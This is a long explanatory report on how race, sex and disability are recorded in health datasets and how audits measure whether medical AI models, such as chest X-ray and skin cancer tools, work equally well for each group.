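# Race, sex and disability in health datasets, and how well health AI works for each group

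## Health datasets, patient groups and unequal accuracy

Health AI is software that learns from medical data to help with a clinical task, such as finding disease on a scan, predicting who will fall ill or turning a patient's speech into text. The data come from hospital archives, research studies and recordings, which include some groups of people far more than others. A group here means people who share a recorded race or ethnicity, a recorded sex, or a disability. Researchers worry that a model will work less well for groups that were rare in its data. A more basic worry is that many records do not show who belongs to which group, so nobody can use them to check whether a model works equally well for each one.

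### Making and testing a health model

A model that reads chest X-rays learns from training data, a set of example images. Each image is paired with a label, the answer that the model learns to predict, such as whether the patient has fluid around the lungs. Having radiologists label hundreds of thousands of images by hand would be expensive, so developers often take labels from the reports that radiologists wrote during ordinary care. For *CheXpert* (2019), a public set of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, the developers wrote a program that searched the reports for 14 observations and recorded any uncertainty the radiologists expressed.

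The trained model gives each new image a score, which is higher when the finding is more likely. A hospital needs a yes or a no, so the developers choose a threshold, and the model flags every image that scores at or above it and clears the rest. A lower threshold catches more ill people but raises more false alarms. Usually the same threshold applies to all patients.

Developers then measure the model on test data, which they kept out of training, because a model can do well on familiar images by memorising them. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), researchers divided MIMIC-CXR, a public set of X-rays from a Boston hospital, into 34,400 images for training, 1,811 for validation (checking choices during development) and 1,430 for testing, with no patient in more than one part. They drew the test images evenly from White, Black, Asian and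 Hispanic patients. They also tested the model on 51,627 CheXpert images from Stanford, since a model that works in one hospital may do worse in another.

### Measuring accuracy for each group

Suppose that the developers test their X-ray model on 1,200 people from two groups. The counts here are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 1,000 | 200 |
| Ill people | 200 | 20 |
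| Prevalence | 20% | 10% |
| Ill people flagged | 160 | 12 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Healthy people | 800 | 180 |
| Healthy people cleared | 720 | 171 |
| Specificity | 90% | 95% |
| Accuracy (all correct answers) | 88% | 91.5% |

Prevalence is the fraction of a group that has the condition. Sensitivity is the fraction of ill people whom the model flags, and specificity is the fraction of healthy people whom it clears. Many papers give the false positive rate instead, which is 100% minus the specificity. Underdiagnosis means calling an ill person healthy, which happens to 20% of the ill people in group A and 40% of those in group B. A performance gap is the difference in a model's accuracy or error between two groups. The sensitivity gap here is 20 percentage points.

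Plain accuracy hides this gap and even reverses it. Group B has the higher accuracy because nine in ten of its members are healthy, and the model rarely misclassifies healthy people. Real data show the same pattern. Across the subgroups of X-ray patients in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 and prevalence from 0.08 to 0.61, although prevalence did not explain all of the variation in accuracy. In *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity*, a model that detects blocked airways from chest X-rays had a sensitivity 32 percentage points lower for Asian than for White patients and a specificity 14 points higher. Blocked airways were also less common among the Asian patients.

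Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold, but AUROC does not. It is the chance that the model scores a random ill person above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. (AUROC is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and the curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold.) For example, three ill people in group A might have scores of 50, 70 and 90, and three healthy people scores of 25, 35 and 60. The ill person scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of an ill and a healthy person, so the AUROC is 0.89. If group B has the same scores but each is 20 points lower, its AUROC is also 0.89. But with the threshold at 50, the model flags all three ill people in group A and only two in group B, and it falsely flags one healthy person in group A and none in group B.

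Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found a similar pattern in real X-rays. They built 117 chest X-ray models on nine public image encoders, the parts of a model that turn a picture into a list of numbers, and tested them in two hospitals. No model had a statistically significant difference in AUROC between racial groups, so chance could account for the differences they saw. False positive rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital, with a median gap of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 models at the other, with a median gap of 6. Unlike a gap in AUROC, which calls for a better model, a gap in false positive rates may need only a different threshold, though Lotfinia and colleagues did not test this.

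Accuracy estimates are also less precise for small groups. Group B has 20 ill people, so one more correct flag would raise its sensitivity by five percentage points. In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, a heart model had an AUROC of 0.786 for White patients, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 0.781 to 0.791. For Asian patients, with about a twentieth as many cases, the AUROC was 0.806, with a wider interval of 0.783 to 0.830. Even if a model works equally well for everyone, its scores for the best and worst groups will differ a little in any test.

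Speech recognition systems need another measure, the word error rate, which is the number of words wrongly added, dropped or replaced in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. If a patient speaks ten words and the software drops one and replaces two, the rate is 30%.

### Where the data come from

Each source of health data leaves people out in its own way. A clinical trial enrols people who meet its entry rules and can get to the clinic. A volunteer cohort, in which researchers follow thousands of people for years, includes only those who come forward, and they tend to be healthier and better off than other people. *Bias-Mitigated AI as a Foundation for Resilient and Effective Health Systems* (Barbosa da Silva, Birminghamm and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 80% of participants in genome-wide association studies, which search for links between genes and disease, have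 been of European descent. That group makes up 16% of the world's population.

A hospital's records cover only the patients it treated, so they reflect its neighbourhood and its patients' insurance. In Lotfinia and colleagues' chest X-ray data, 1,567 of the 2,082 Black test patients came from the Boston hospital, and 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from Stanford. A developer who pools data from the two hospitals can easily mistake a difference between hospitals for a difference between races.

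Voice recordings often come from people who read sentences aloud into a phone or microphone. This excludes people who cannot read the prompts or who tire quickly, and discourages people with dysarthria, a condition in which weak or poorly controlled muscles make speech hard to understand.

A group is under-represented when its share of the data is smaller than its share of the people the model is meant to serve. Most arguments are about the second share, as the history of women in drug trials shows.

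### The exclusion of women from clinical research

Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for nausea in early pregnancy, had harmed about 8,000 children by 1962, many of them born with malformed limbs. DES, a hormone prescribed to prevent miscarriage, was found decades later to cause a rare vaginal cancer in some daughters of the women who took it. Although both injuries arose in ordinary medical care rather than research, they hardened opinion against enrolling women who might become pregnant, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Women and Health Research* (1994). In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised that such women join drug trials only after animal studies of reproduction and the first tests of whether the drug works. The National Academies' *Women's Participation in Clinical Research* notes that the guideline made an exception for life-threatening diseases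 and allowed these women into later, larger trials.

Some famous heart studies enrolled no women. One followed 12,866 men at high risk of heart disease, and another gave aspirin or a placebo to 22,071 male doctors. Defenders of these studies pointed to an apparent epidemic of heart disease among middle-aged men. Women tend to develop heart disease 10 to 15 years later than men, but it is the leading cause of death for both.

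The extent of the exclusion across medicine is less clear. In 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that women were underrepresented in trials of more than 60% of the drugs it examined, meaning they made up a smaller share of participants than of people with the disease. Many at the FDA and in the drug industry disputed that definition. The Institute of Medicine's committee reviewed the literature and found too little evidence to tell whether women had taken part in clinical studies overall to the same extent as men.

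In 1986 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began urging applicants to include women, but auditors found in 1990 that it had no way to measure the effect. In 1993 the FDA withdrew its 1977 restriction, and Congress required NIH to ensure that women and members of minority groups take part in its clinical research. The law allows exceptions, but trials cannot exclude people because of cost. Trials must also allow a valid analysis of whether a treatment affects these groups differently. According to NIH's *Revision* (2025), the current policy, a valid analysis need not have high statistical power, so a trial can comply and still enrol too few people to detect a real difference.

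NIH (2026) counted just over 11 million people in the research it funded in fiscal year 2025, of whom 57.8% were female and 35.3% male. Race was unknown for 20.7% of those at US sites. The figures cover sex, race, ethnicity and age, but not disability.

### Race, sex and disability as recorded fields

A model's developers see race only as a database field, which one person filled in using categories that someone else chose. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House agency, sets the categories for federal data and describes them as a sociopolitical construct with no biological or genetic basis. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) describes how they have changed. The 1977 version had four races and classified people of mixed descent by how their community saw them. The 1997 version separated Asians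 from Pacific Islanders and made self-identification the preferred method. The 2024 version merged race and Hispanic ethnicity into one question and added a Middle Eastern or North African category for people whom agencies had previously counted as White. Agencies have until March 2029 to comply, but New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that the Trump administration had begun a new review. "White" may therefore cover different people in old and new hospital records.

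Race and ethnicity fields in health records are often wrong as well as incomplete. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, 2025) reports that hospital clerks have guessed patients' race from surname or appearance. One New York health system had no race or ethnicity on file for 57.9% of its 2.5 million patients. Sensitivity and specificity can measure these fields' accuracy, with self-report as the true answer. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a study in which health records correctly identified 98.8% of patients who were not Black but only 70.9% of those who were.

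Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024), in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, asked 4,333 parents in Michigan about their children's race. Health records matched the parents' answers exactly for 41% to 78% of children, depending on the health system, and for 79% to 88% once the researchers merged the categories into five or six broad ones. Errors this common can hide a real gap in performance between groups or produce a false one.

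Sex refers to bodily traits such as chromosomes, hormones and reproductive organs, and gender to how people identify and live. Most health datasets have a single field for sex or gender, with two values, and researchers use the two words loosely. Lotfinia and colleagues, for instance, use "gender" in their title but compare patients by recorded sex. Researchers cannot tell from such a field how well a model works for transgender or intersex people. NIH's 2025 policy replaced "sex/gender" with "sex" to follow an executive order, but NIH (2025) told applicants that the policy was otherwise "substantially unchanged".

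Disability is harder to record in a single field than race or sex. It includes blindness, deafness, paralysis, intellectual disability and chronic pain, and one person may have several of these or acquire one late in life. It also depends on a person's surroundings. A wheelchair user faces a barrier at a clinic whose X-ray machine works only for people who can stand, but not at one with an adjustable machine. A diagnosis code can record the impairment but not the barrier, and many records contain neither, often because the form has no place for them.

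### Three separate questions

Discussions of bias in health AI often treat three separate questions as one: who is in the data, how well a model works for each group, and whether the make-up of the data causes the difference. Barbosa da Silva and colleagues write, "When data are nonrepresentative, bias often follows." Their example is a skin cancer system, trained mostly on light skin, whose accuracy nearly halved for Black patients. The explanation is plausible, but each question needs its own kind of evidence.

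Counting the patients in each group shows who is in a dataset, without running a model. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined parts of three public chest X-ray datasets, in which women made up 34.4%, 45.4% and 52.9% of patients. These counts are incomplete when patients' sex or race is not recorded. For one large portion of MIMIC-CXR, *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) could establish sex for 94.6% of patients and race for 79.0%.

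Measuring how well a model works for each group requires test data that records people's groups and includes enough people from each. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) compared White, Black and Asian patients and excluded all others because there were too few of them to analyse reliably. When a group makes up a small share of the data, a performance gap can go unnoticed, whether or not the small share caused it.

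Testing a finished model cannot establish why its accuracy differs between groups. In *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, a model that predicts cancer from medical records had an AUROC of 0.901 for White patients and 0.870 for Black patients. The researchers attributed the model's uneven performance to a database with more White patients and more men. Yet the AUROC was 0.900 for women and 0.892 for men, a difference within the margin of error, although the model did better for men when it picked out a small high-risk group. If accuracy depended only on each group's share of the data, the model should have done worse for women on both measures. Differences in prevalence, the choice of threshold and faulty labels can also create a gap, even when the shares stay the same. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), researchers lowered one group's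 accuracy on some datasets by marking a quarter of its ill patients as healthy in the training data.

The direct way to test whether the mix of training data causes differences between groups is to change the mix, keep everything else the same and test the resulting models on the same people. Lotfinia and colleagues did a version of this when they trained some encoders on a race-balanced set of X-rays. The racial groups still had different false positive rates at the shared threshold, and their AUROCs still did not differ significantly.

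## Counts of race and sex in clinical datasets

Most evidence about who is in health data comes from audits, which check whether published studies or regulatory documents give the number of men and women, or of patients in each racial group. These audits mainly measure reporting rather than the makeup of the datasets. A study that leaves out race may have had a more racially mixed set of patients than one that reports it in full. The audits looked for sex, race and often age, but not disability.

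### Published studies of clinical models

Otokiti, Shih and Williams (2025), in *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, searched six databases for studies of models whose output clinicians would use directly in caring for patients. Of these studies, 84% did not report the ethnic make-up of the training data and 31% did not report its gender make-up. The text gives a total of 390 studies, but the percentages fit 396, which is also the total in the results table (335 without ethnicity and 61 with it). The text may leave out six studies from places the researchers did not classify. The share without ethnicity is similar either way, since 335 is 85% of 396 and 86% of 390.

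The country of the study makes a much bigger difference. Of the 70 US studies, 54 gave gender and 39 gave ethnicity. Of the other 326, two thirds gave gender but only 22, or 7%, gave ethnicity. Nearly a third of the whole sample came from China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, where American racial categories would put most patients in one group. Ethnicity was missing from 44% of the US studies, compared with 84% overall, but that is still a lot in a country whose government has defined racial categories since 1977. Readers could seldom work out the missing figures themselves, because only 16% of the models used openly available data.

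Cancer research did worse. *Transparency and Representation in Clinical Research Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Oncology* (D'Amiano, Cheunkarndee and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 118 eligible studies from 2016 to 2021. Sixty reported patients' sex and six reported race. Those six covered 15,369 patients, of whom 87.8% were White, but one study of 6,803 patients, 91.7% of them White, heavily influences that average. Two of the six classified patients only as White or non-White. The other four included 507 Black patients and 92 Asian patients in total, with 75 of the Asian patients in a single study. Six studies are too few to describe the field, and researchers who report race may recruit differently from those who do not.

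The sexes were more evenly represented. Women made up 52.6% of the patients in the 60 studies that reported sex, although men were the majority in 38 of those studies. Breast cancer was the most common subject, which probably explains much of why women were the majority overall.

For skin cancer the more useful field is skin tone, which dermatologists usually grade on the Fitzpatrick scale, six types defined by how skin burns and tans. Sollis, Bunnell and colleagues (2026), in *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, reviewed 37 earlier reviews and identified 35 public image datasets, only three of which had skin tone labels. The most widely used collection, the ISIC archive, appeared in 21 of the reviews and has no systematic record of skin type. Sollis and colleagues inferred that more than 70% of datasets came from light-skinned populations because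 over 70% of the contributors were in North America, Europe or Oceania. This is a reasonable guess, and a better estimate would require skin tone labels.

Even researchers who had data from darker-skinned patients rarely reported how well their models worked for them. One of the 37 reviews found 22 studies in which people of colour made up at least 10% of the training data, and none of the 22 gave accuracy by skin type. Another review found that one of 114 studies gave results for every skin type.

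Reporting looks somewhat better in eye research. According to *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* (2026), 58.6% of AI studies in highly cited ophthalmology journals from 2020 to 2023 gave sex or gender, and 35.8% gave race, ethnicity or ancestry. Reporting has not improved with newer kinds of model. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (2025) covers 30 studies of language models that condense medical notes. Nineteen used US data, and three gave patients' sex, race and ethnicity.

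### Where the patients live

An early, much-quoted audit counted where patients came from, not their race or sex. Three Stanford researchers, Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz, examined five years of papers that trained deep-learning models for diagnosis. *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data* (2020), a brief from the university's AI institute, Stanford HAI, explained the concern to policymakers. Stanford HAI reported that, among US studies whose data the researchers could place, 71% used patients from at least one of California, Massachusetts and New York, and about 60% used patients only from those states. Thirty-four states contributed no patients. Otokiti and colleagues overstate the finding, citing it as 70% to 90%.

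It describes 56 studies from before 2020, and some developers have since used data from a much wider area. The 2021 paper *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* tested software on brain scans from 44 states and 204 cities. Those were test data, so they do not show where the training scans came from. The wide spread of cities also makes a mix of races likely but does not prove it.

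In *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, Chen, Li and Lin (2026) looked for studies, published up to January 2024, of models that regulators had approved or hospitals were using. They found 510 and excluded 339 that gave too little information on patients or performance. Of the remaining 171 studies, 164 gave a location. China had 47, the United States 31, the United Kingdom 11 and South Korea 10, and none came from a low-income country.

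Only 83 of the 171 studies reported how many patients were men and how many were women. In 53 of them, the smaller group made up less than about 41% of patients, with more men in 26 studies and more women in 27. Some of this imbalance must come from diseases that are more common in one sex. The racial figures, 49.1% White and 42.6% Asian, need more caution because Chen and colleagues inferred race from the country when a study did not give it, matching world regions to American census categories. A Black patient in a European hospital could easily be counted as White.

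### Commercial radiology software

The audits so far mix research prototypes with working products. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) included only products on sale. They searched PubMed and a register of AI products with European approval for peer-reviewed studies since 2010 that tested a radiology product on patients from outside its development data. They found 545 such studies up to November 2024, covering 252 products from 142 manufacturers. More than half of the products (135) had only one study.

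The team checked whether each study split its patients by sex, age or race, and whether it then reported the product's accuracy for at least two of those groups. A mean age did not count as a split by age.

| | Gave numbers of patients | Gave results by group | Gave both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 | 62 | 59 |
| Age | 79 | 67 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 | 9 | 8 |
| Any of these | 392 | 83 | 77 |

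The row for sex leaves out 92 studies of breast, prostate and other sex-specific imaging. Of the other 453 studies, 366 (81%) gave the numbers of men and women. Most researchers therefore already had what they needed to compare the sexes, but only about one in six of them published the comparison. Of all 545 studies, 45 (8%) gave any numbers by race, and 12 of those had patients almost entirely from one group, which leaves little to compare. Eight studies gave both patient numbers and accuracy by race.

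Reporting of results by group did not clearly improve over time. Walston and colleagues estimated that the odds of a study giving such results (the number of studies that gave them divided by the number that did not) rose by about 4% with each later year of publication, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 4% to a rise of 13%. For results by race, they estimated a fall of about 8% a year, though with nine studies that could easily be chance. Researchers did become more likely to state who their patients were, with the odds rising about 6.5% a year.

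Studies with manufacturer funding were as likely as others to give results by group, with an odds ratio of 1.01 and an interval from 0.49 to 1.92. Manufacturers may have a commercial reason not to report by group, since they gain nothing by publishing a weak result for one group. The data do not support this explanation, but they do not rule it out either, because the interval includes both a halving and a near doubling of the odds. One person searched for and selected the studies, so the review may have missed or misjudged some, but it would take a great many errors to change the finding for race.

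### How much an average can conceal

Walston and colleagues also worked out how badly a product could serve one group while its published average stayed the same. Overall sensitivity is a weighted average:

overall sensitivity = share × group's sensitivity + (1 − share) × everyone else's sensitivity

The group's sensitivity is lowest when the software catches every ill person outside the group, so that all its misses fall inside it. Setting everyone else's sensitivity to 1 and rearranging gives

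lowest possible group sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / share

The paper's example is Lunit Insight CXR, a chest X-ray product and the most studied in the review. Across 27 studies its sensitivity averaged 84%, and women averaged 47% of the patients. The formula gives a minimum sensitivity for women of 1 − 0.16/0.47, or 66%. Among 100 ill patients, 47 of them women, the software would miss 16. If all 16 were women, it would have caught 31 of the 47 women.

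The share in the formula has to be the group's share of ill patients, because sensitivity is calculated only from people who are ill. Walston and colleagues used women's share of all patients, which equals their share of ill patients only if the disease is equally common in both sexes. If women are 47% of the people tested but only 30 of the 100 who are ill, the software could miss 16 of those 30, giving a sensitivity of 47% for women. If women are 60 of the 100, the lowest possible sensitivity for them is 73%. For specificity, the formula should use the group's share of healthy patients.

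The lowest possible sensitivity is much lower for small groups. Asian patients made up a median of 14% of patients in the datasets that reported race. If 14 of 100 ill patients were Asian, software with 84% overall sensitivity could miss all 14. The same is true at any overall sensitivity up to 86%. At 95%, sensitivity for Asian patients could still be as low as 64%.

These are limits, not estimates, because real software would hardly ever catch every ill man and make all its mistakes on women. The same average could come from perfect results for women and 70% for men, so the formula cannot show which group does worse. It does show that an overall figure cannot replace results for each group, and that the figure guarantees less about smaller groups. Results for each group also need enough ill patients to be reliable, and Walston and colleagues judged 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets probably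 too small to compare even men with women.

### Products approved in the United States and Japan

Outside journals, the FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for each device it clears, and by May 2025 it had cleared 1,247 devices that use AI. Nearly all of them took the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Many summaries contain little evidence because this route does not require independent clinical evidence for every new device.

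Four teams have searched them. *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) and *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) cover nearly the same set, going back to 1995. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers devices from 2024, and *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) covers those from 2021 to 2025.

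| | Summaries | Gave race or ethnicity | Gave results by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muralidharan and colleagues | 692 (1995–2023) | 3.6% | no figure |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 (1995–2023) | 4.5% | 8.7% |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168 (2024) | 15.5% | no figure |
| Salih and colleagues | 1,105 (2021–2025) | no figure | 11.8% |

The discussion in Muralidharan and colleagues' paper puts race reporting at 14.5%, but its results give 25 of 692 summaries (3.6%). The lower figure is the one to use, and it fits Lin and colleagues' count. Of the 60 summaries in which Lin and colleagues found results by group, 49 compared the sexes and 17 compared races. Salih and colleagues give 25%, which is higher than the table's figure, because they divided 130 summaries by the 519 that passed their screening. They had excluded the other 586 for containing no relevant evidence, so 130 of 1,105 (12%) is the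 fairer rate for the whole field. Some of the 130 may have compared clinical groups, such as people with different diagnoses, rather than sexes or races.

Reporting to the FDA has improved. Lin and colleagues found results by group in 2.5% of summaries from before 2021 and 19.3% of later ones. In Salih and colleagues' smaller sample, the rate rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025. The FDA's January 2021 action plan on AI devices may have helped. These increases are compatible with the flat trend Walston and colleagues found in journal papers, which are separate documents from regulatory summaries and often written by different people. Even so, only 26 of the 168 devices cleared in 2024 came with any information on race, and 73 came with information on sex.

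Japan's regulator, the PMDA, had approved 20 AI products for radiology by the end of 2024. Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, read their package inserts, the leaflets that Japanese law requires for medical devices. None gave the sex of the patients in the main test of the software. Sixteen gave no information about the patients except the number of cases. Of the other four, three named the patients' country and one gave their age, as "fetus". Three inserts gave accuracy separately for each make of scanner, so manufacturers can break down their results when they think a difference matters to the buyer.

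When a summary or leaflet gives little detail, the company may still have done the analysis and kept it private, or shown it to the regulator in confidence. A hospital choosing a product is in much the same position as if nobody had done the analysis, because it cannot see the results.

### Composition of two widely used datasets

Much research relies on a few public datasets, whose patients can be counted directly. One is CheXpertPlus, a version of Stanford's CheXpert chest X-ray collection with added patient information. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* set aside a tenth of its images, 22,281, for testing. Of these, 59% came from men. Patients recorded as White accounted for 57% of the images, Asian patients for 11% and Black patients for 5%. The remaining 27% came from patients in other categories or with no recorded race.

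Whether Black patients are under-represented in CheXpert depends on whom the model is for. About 12% of Americans in the 2020 census were Black and 6% were Asian, so a product for the whole country would have too few images of Black patients and more than enough of Asian patients. For the people who come to Stanford's hospital, the proportions may be close to right, since the images are of that hospital's own patients. The figures also count images rather than patients, and CheXpert has more than three images per patient on average, so very ill people count for more because they have more X-rays.

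MIMIC-IV, a set of health records used in a great deal of intensive care research, comes from one hospital in Boston. PhysioNet, the site that distributes it, describes its subjects as patients admitted to the emergency department or an intensive care unit. According to documentation from Brown University, the hospital part of version 3.1 covers 223,452 patients, of whom 117,736 (52.7%) are women. That overall share is a poor guide to the data behind any particular model, because developers first select patients with the condition of interest. Women might be half of the hospital's patients but a third of those with a certain kind of heart attack, and the one-third share is what matters for a heart attack model.

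### Errors in the race field

Counts of race depend on what someone entered on a form, and those entries can be wrong as well as missing. Tsalidis and colleagues describe a study of patients who had stayed in two different hospitals. White and Black patients usually had the same race on file at both, but patients in every other category often did not. At two New York clinics, 33% and 22% of surveyed patients identified themselves differently from how the clinic's database listed them. These errors arise partly because clerks dislike asking about race, and in one survey 28% of people were uncomfortable telling them.

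Such errors can distort a count. Suppose that a hospital has 1,000 patients, 100 of them Black, and that its records correctly identify 70.9% of the Black patients and 98.8% of everyone else, the rates cited in *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems*. The records will list about 71 of the 100 as Black, along with about 11 of the other 900. An auditor will count 82 Black patients and report that they make up 8% of the total, when the true share is 10%. About one in eight of the patients recorded as Black is not Black, which will also make any measure of how well a model works for Black patients less accurate.

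Recording errors can also inflate the count of a rare group, because even a small fraction of everyone else, placed in the group by mistake, can outnumber its real members. If 10 of 1,000 patients are Native American and 1.2% of the other 990 are wrongly recorded as Native American, the group's count would include about 12 people who are not Native American.

Counts also depend on how records from different hospitals are merged. Tsalidis and colleagues worked on CHoRUS, an NIH-funded project to assemble records of more than 100,000 critically ill patients from several hospitals. All sites had the two standard federal options for ethnicity, but some had over 100 subcategories beneath them. Some sites let patients choose several races, while others offered a single "multiracial" box. Anyone who merges these records must decide how to count a patient who is both Black and White, and the decision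 changes the totals for both groups. Missing entries require a similar decision. In the CheXpertPlus test images, Black patients are 5% of the total but 7% of those recorded as White, Black or Asian.

Sex is recorded more completely than race, which is one reason the figures for sex are more reliable. If a racial group's recorded share differs by a few percentage points between two datasets or two years, differences in the forms alone could be the cause. A gap as large as 5% versus 12% is harder to explain this way.

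### Small shares and accuracy

A group's small share of a dataset does not necessarily mean that a model will work worse for that group. A model trained on the rest of the CheXpertPlus dataset to detect an enlarged heart found the condition in 60% of the images from Black patients who had it, compared with 43% for White patients and 48% for Asian patients. Black patients therefore had the highest sensitivity, despite having the fewest images of the three groups. They also had the lowest specificity, 89% compared with 94% for White patients, so the model was more likely to label a Black patient's heart as enlarged whether or not it was. AUROC was almost the same, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.85 for White patients.

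Chen and colleagues' deployed models show a slight difference in the opposite direction. Average accuracy was 82.0% in studies of White and Asian patients and 79.7% in studies of Black and multiracial patients, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The models outperformed human practitioners by a statistically significant margin only among White and Asian patients, which Chen and colleagues present as an advantage confined to well-represented groups. But the comparison for Black and multiracial patients included far fewer people, so a real advantage there could also have failed to reach significance. An audit can identify groups with no published results, but finding out whether the models are worse for them requires testing.

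## Disability in health records and movement data

The audits of clinical models counted patients by sex and race, but they could not have counted disabled patients in the same way because most datasets do not show who is disabled. Emeto (2026), in *Navigating a new era in cardiovascular disease epidemiology*, notes that disability is rarely a structured field (one with a fixed place and a fixed set of answers) in health records or in biobanks, the research collections that link volunteers' health data to samples such as blood. An estimated 1.3 billion people, 16% of the world's population, have a significant disability.

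### Why records do not show disability

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required the US health department to set standards for federal data on race, ethnicity, sex, primary language and disability. But *Have Almost Fifty Years Of Disability Civil Rights Laws Achieved Equitable Care?* reports that health systems still do not routinely ask patients about disability. *Disability disclosure in healthcare settings for individuals with developmental disabilities* reports that this gap remained in 2025.

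Clinics can quickly collect information related to disability. In 2019 a university eye clinic began asking patients about accessibility requests as they booked appointments. *Identifying Accessibility Requests for Patients With Disabilities* reports that answers were missing for 25.3% of visits in the first three months and for under 1% in the next nine. But patients who booked online never saw the questions.

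Without such a field, researchers use diagnosis codes, which name a condition but not what the person can do. Two people with multiple sclerosis have the same code even if one runs and the other uses a wheelchair. A code also appears only when a clinician enters it, so a study of insurance claims counts someone as disabled only in years when a visit produced the right code. *Alcohol use disorder diagnoses among commercially insured US adults* acknowledges that this undercounts disabled people in its dataset of over 40 million.

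The only information on functioning that Medicare, the US government's insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, has for everyone it covers is whether they first qualified because of disability. Mathews, Martino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use of Claims Data to Screen for Functional Limitations Among Medicare Beneficiaries* that this includes only disabilities that began before 65 and affected work. It therefore misses people who, for example, lose the ability to walk at 70.

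### Survey questions on functioning

Surveys usually ask people what they have difficulty doing. The six questions of the American Community Survey (ACS-6), the US federal standard, cover seeing, hearing, walking, remembering, self-care and running errands, and a "yes" to any of them counts as a disability. The Washington Group Short Set, which many countries use, replaces errands with communicating and offers four answers to each question. People count as disabled only if they have "a lot of difficulty" with at least one activity or cannot do it at all.

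*A comparative analysis of self-identification and functional measures of disability* (Rennane and Morris, 2025) compared the answers that 7,950 US adults gave in 2023 to both sets of questions and to a direct question about whether they considered themselves disabled.

| Who counts as disabled | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Washington Group questions | about 10% |
| ACS-6 questions | nearly 20% |
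| Washington Group questions or self-identification | 21% |
| ACS-6 questions or self-identification | 26% |

About two thirds of the people who called themselves disabled did not meet the Washington Group definition. Neither set of questions covers psychological conditions, and both are about present difficulties, so they can miss illnesses that come and go. Conversely, a third of the people who met the definition did not consider themselves disabled.

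Survey questions about disability miss some impairments more often than others. *Comparative performance of disability measures* compared the ACS-6 and Washington Group question sets with the definition in US disability law. Among adults with a vision disability, ACS-6 counted 91.4% as disabled and the Washington Group set counted 65.5%. For intellectual disability the figures were 88.9% and 50.9%, and for depression, anxiety or emotional disability they were 80.3% and 46.1%.

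Researchers have to measure disability with the same questions in a dataset and in the population a model will serve to judge whether disabled people are under-represented. A dataset in which 12% of people are disabled by ACS-6 has too few disabled people, but it would seem to have more than enough if compared with the 10% rate from the Washington Group questions.

A single yes-or-no field would also hide large differences between disabled people. In a Danish study that Emeto cites, the rate of new cardiovascular disease was 14% higher in people with borderline or mild intellectual disability than in people with no intellectual disability, and it was 91% higher in those with severe or profound intellectual disability. Emeto therefore recommends recording the type of disability.

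### How disabled people drop out of data

Many trials of heart treatments admit only people who meet criteria on cognition, communication or capacity to consent. Emeto cites an analysis of eligibility criteria which found that exclusions related to disability were widespread and often had no scientific or ethical justification. Obtaining consent is difficult when someone cannot follow a standard information sheet, but researchers can offer simpler materials and help with the decision instead of excluding them.

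Even studies about impairment can exclude many impaired people. In *Wearable technology for mobility measurement in orthopedics and traumatology*, Keppler, Zaccaria and colleagues (2025) tested activity trackers on patients with leg injuries because such devices work best for healthy walkers. The study left out people who had been bedridden before surgery, people with severe neurological disorders, and anyone who scored below 27 out of 30 on a short test of memory and thinking.

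Recruitment methods also exclude people even when no written rule does. Rennane and Morris ran their survey online and expect it missed some people who have trouble using the internet, such as those with intellectual disabilities. Interviews can be too tiring for some people and impossible for others who cannot speak easily. Voice datasets lose people with impaired speech for similar reasons.

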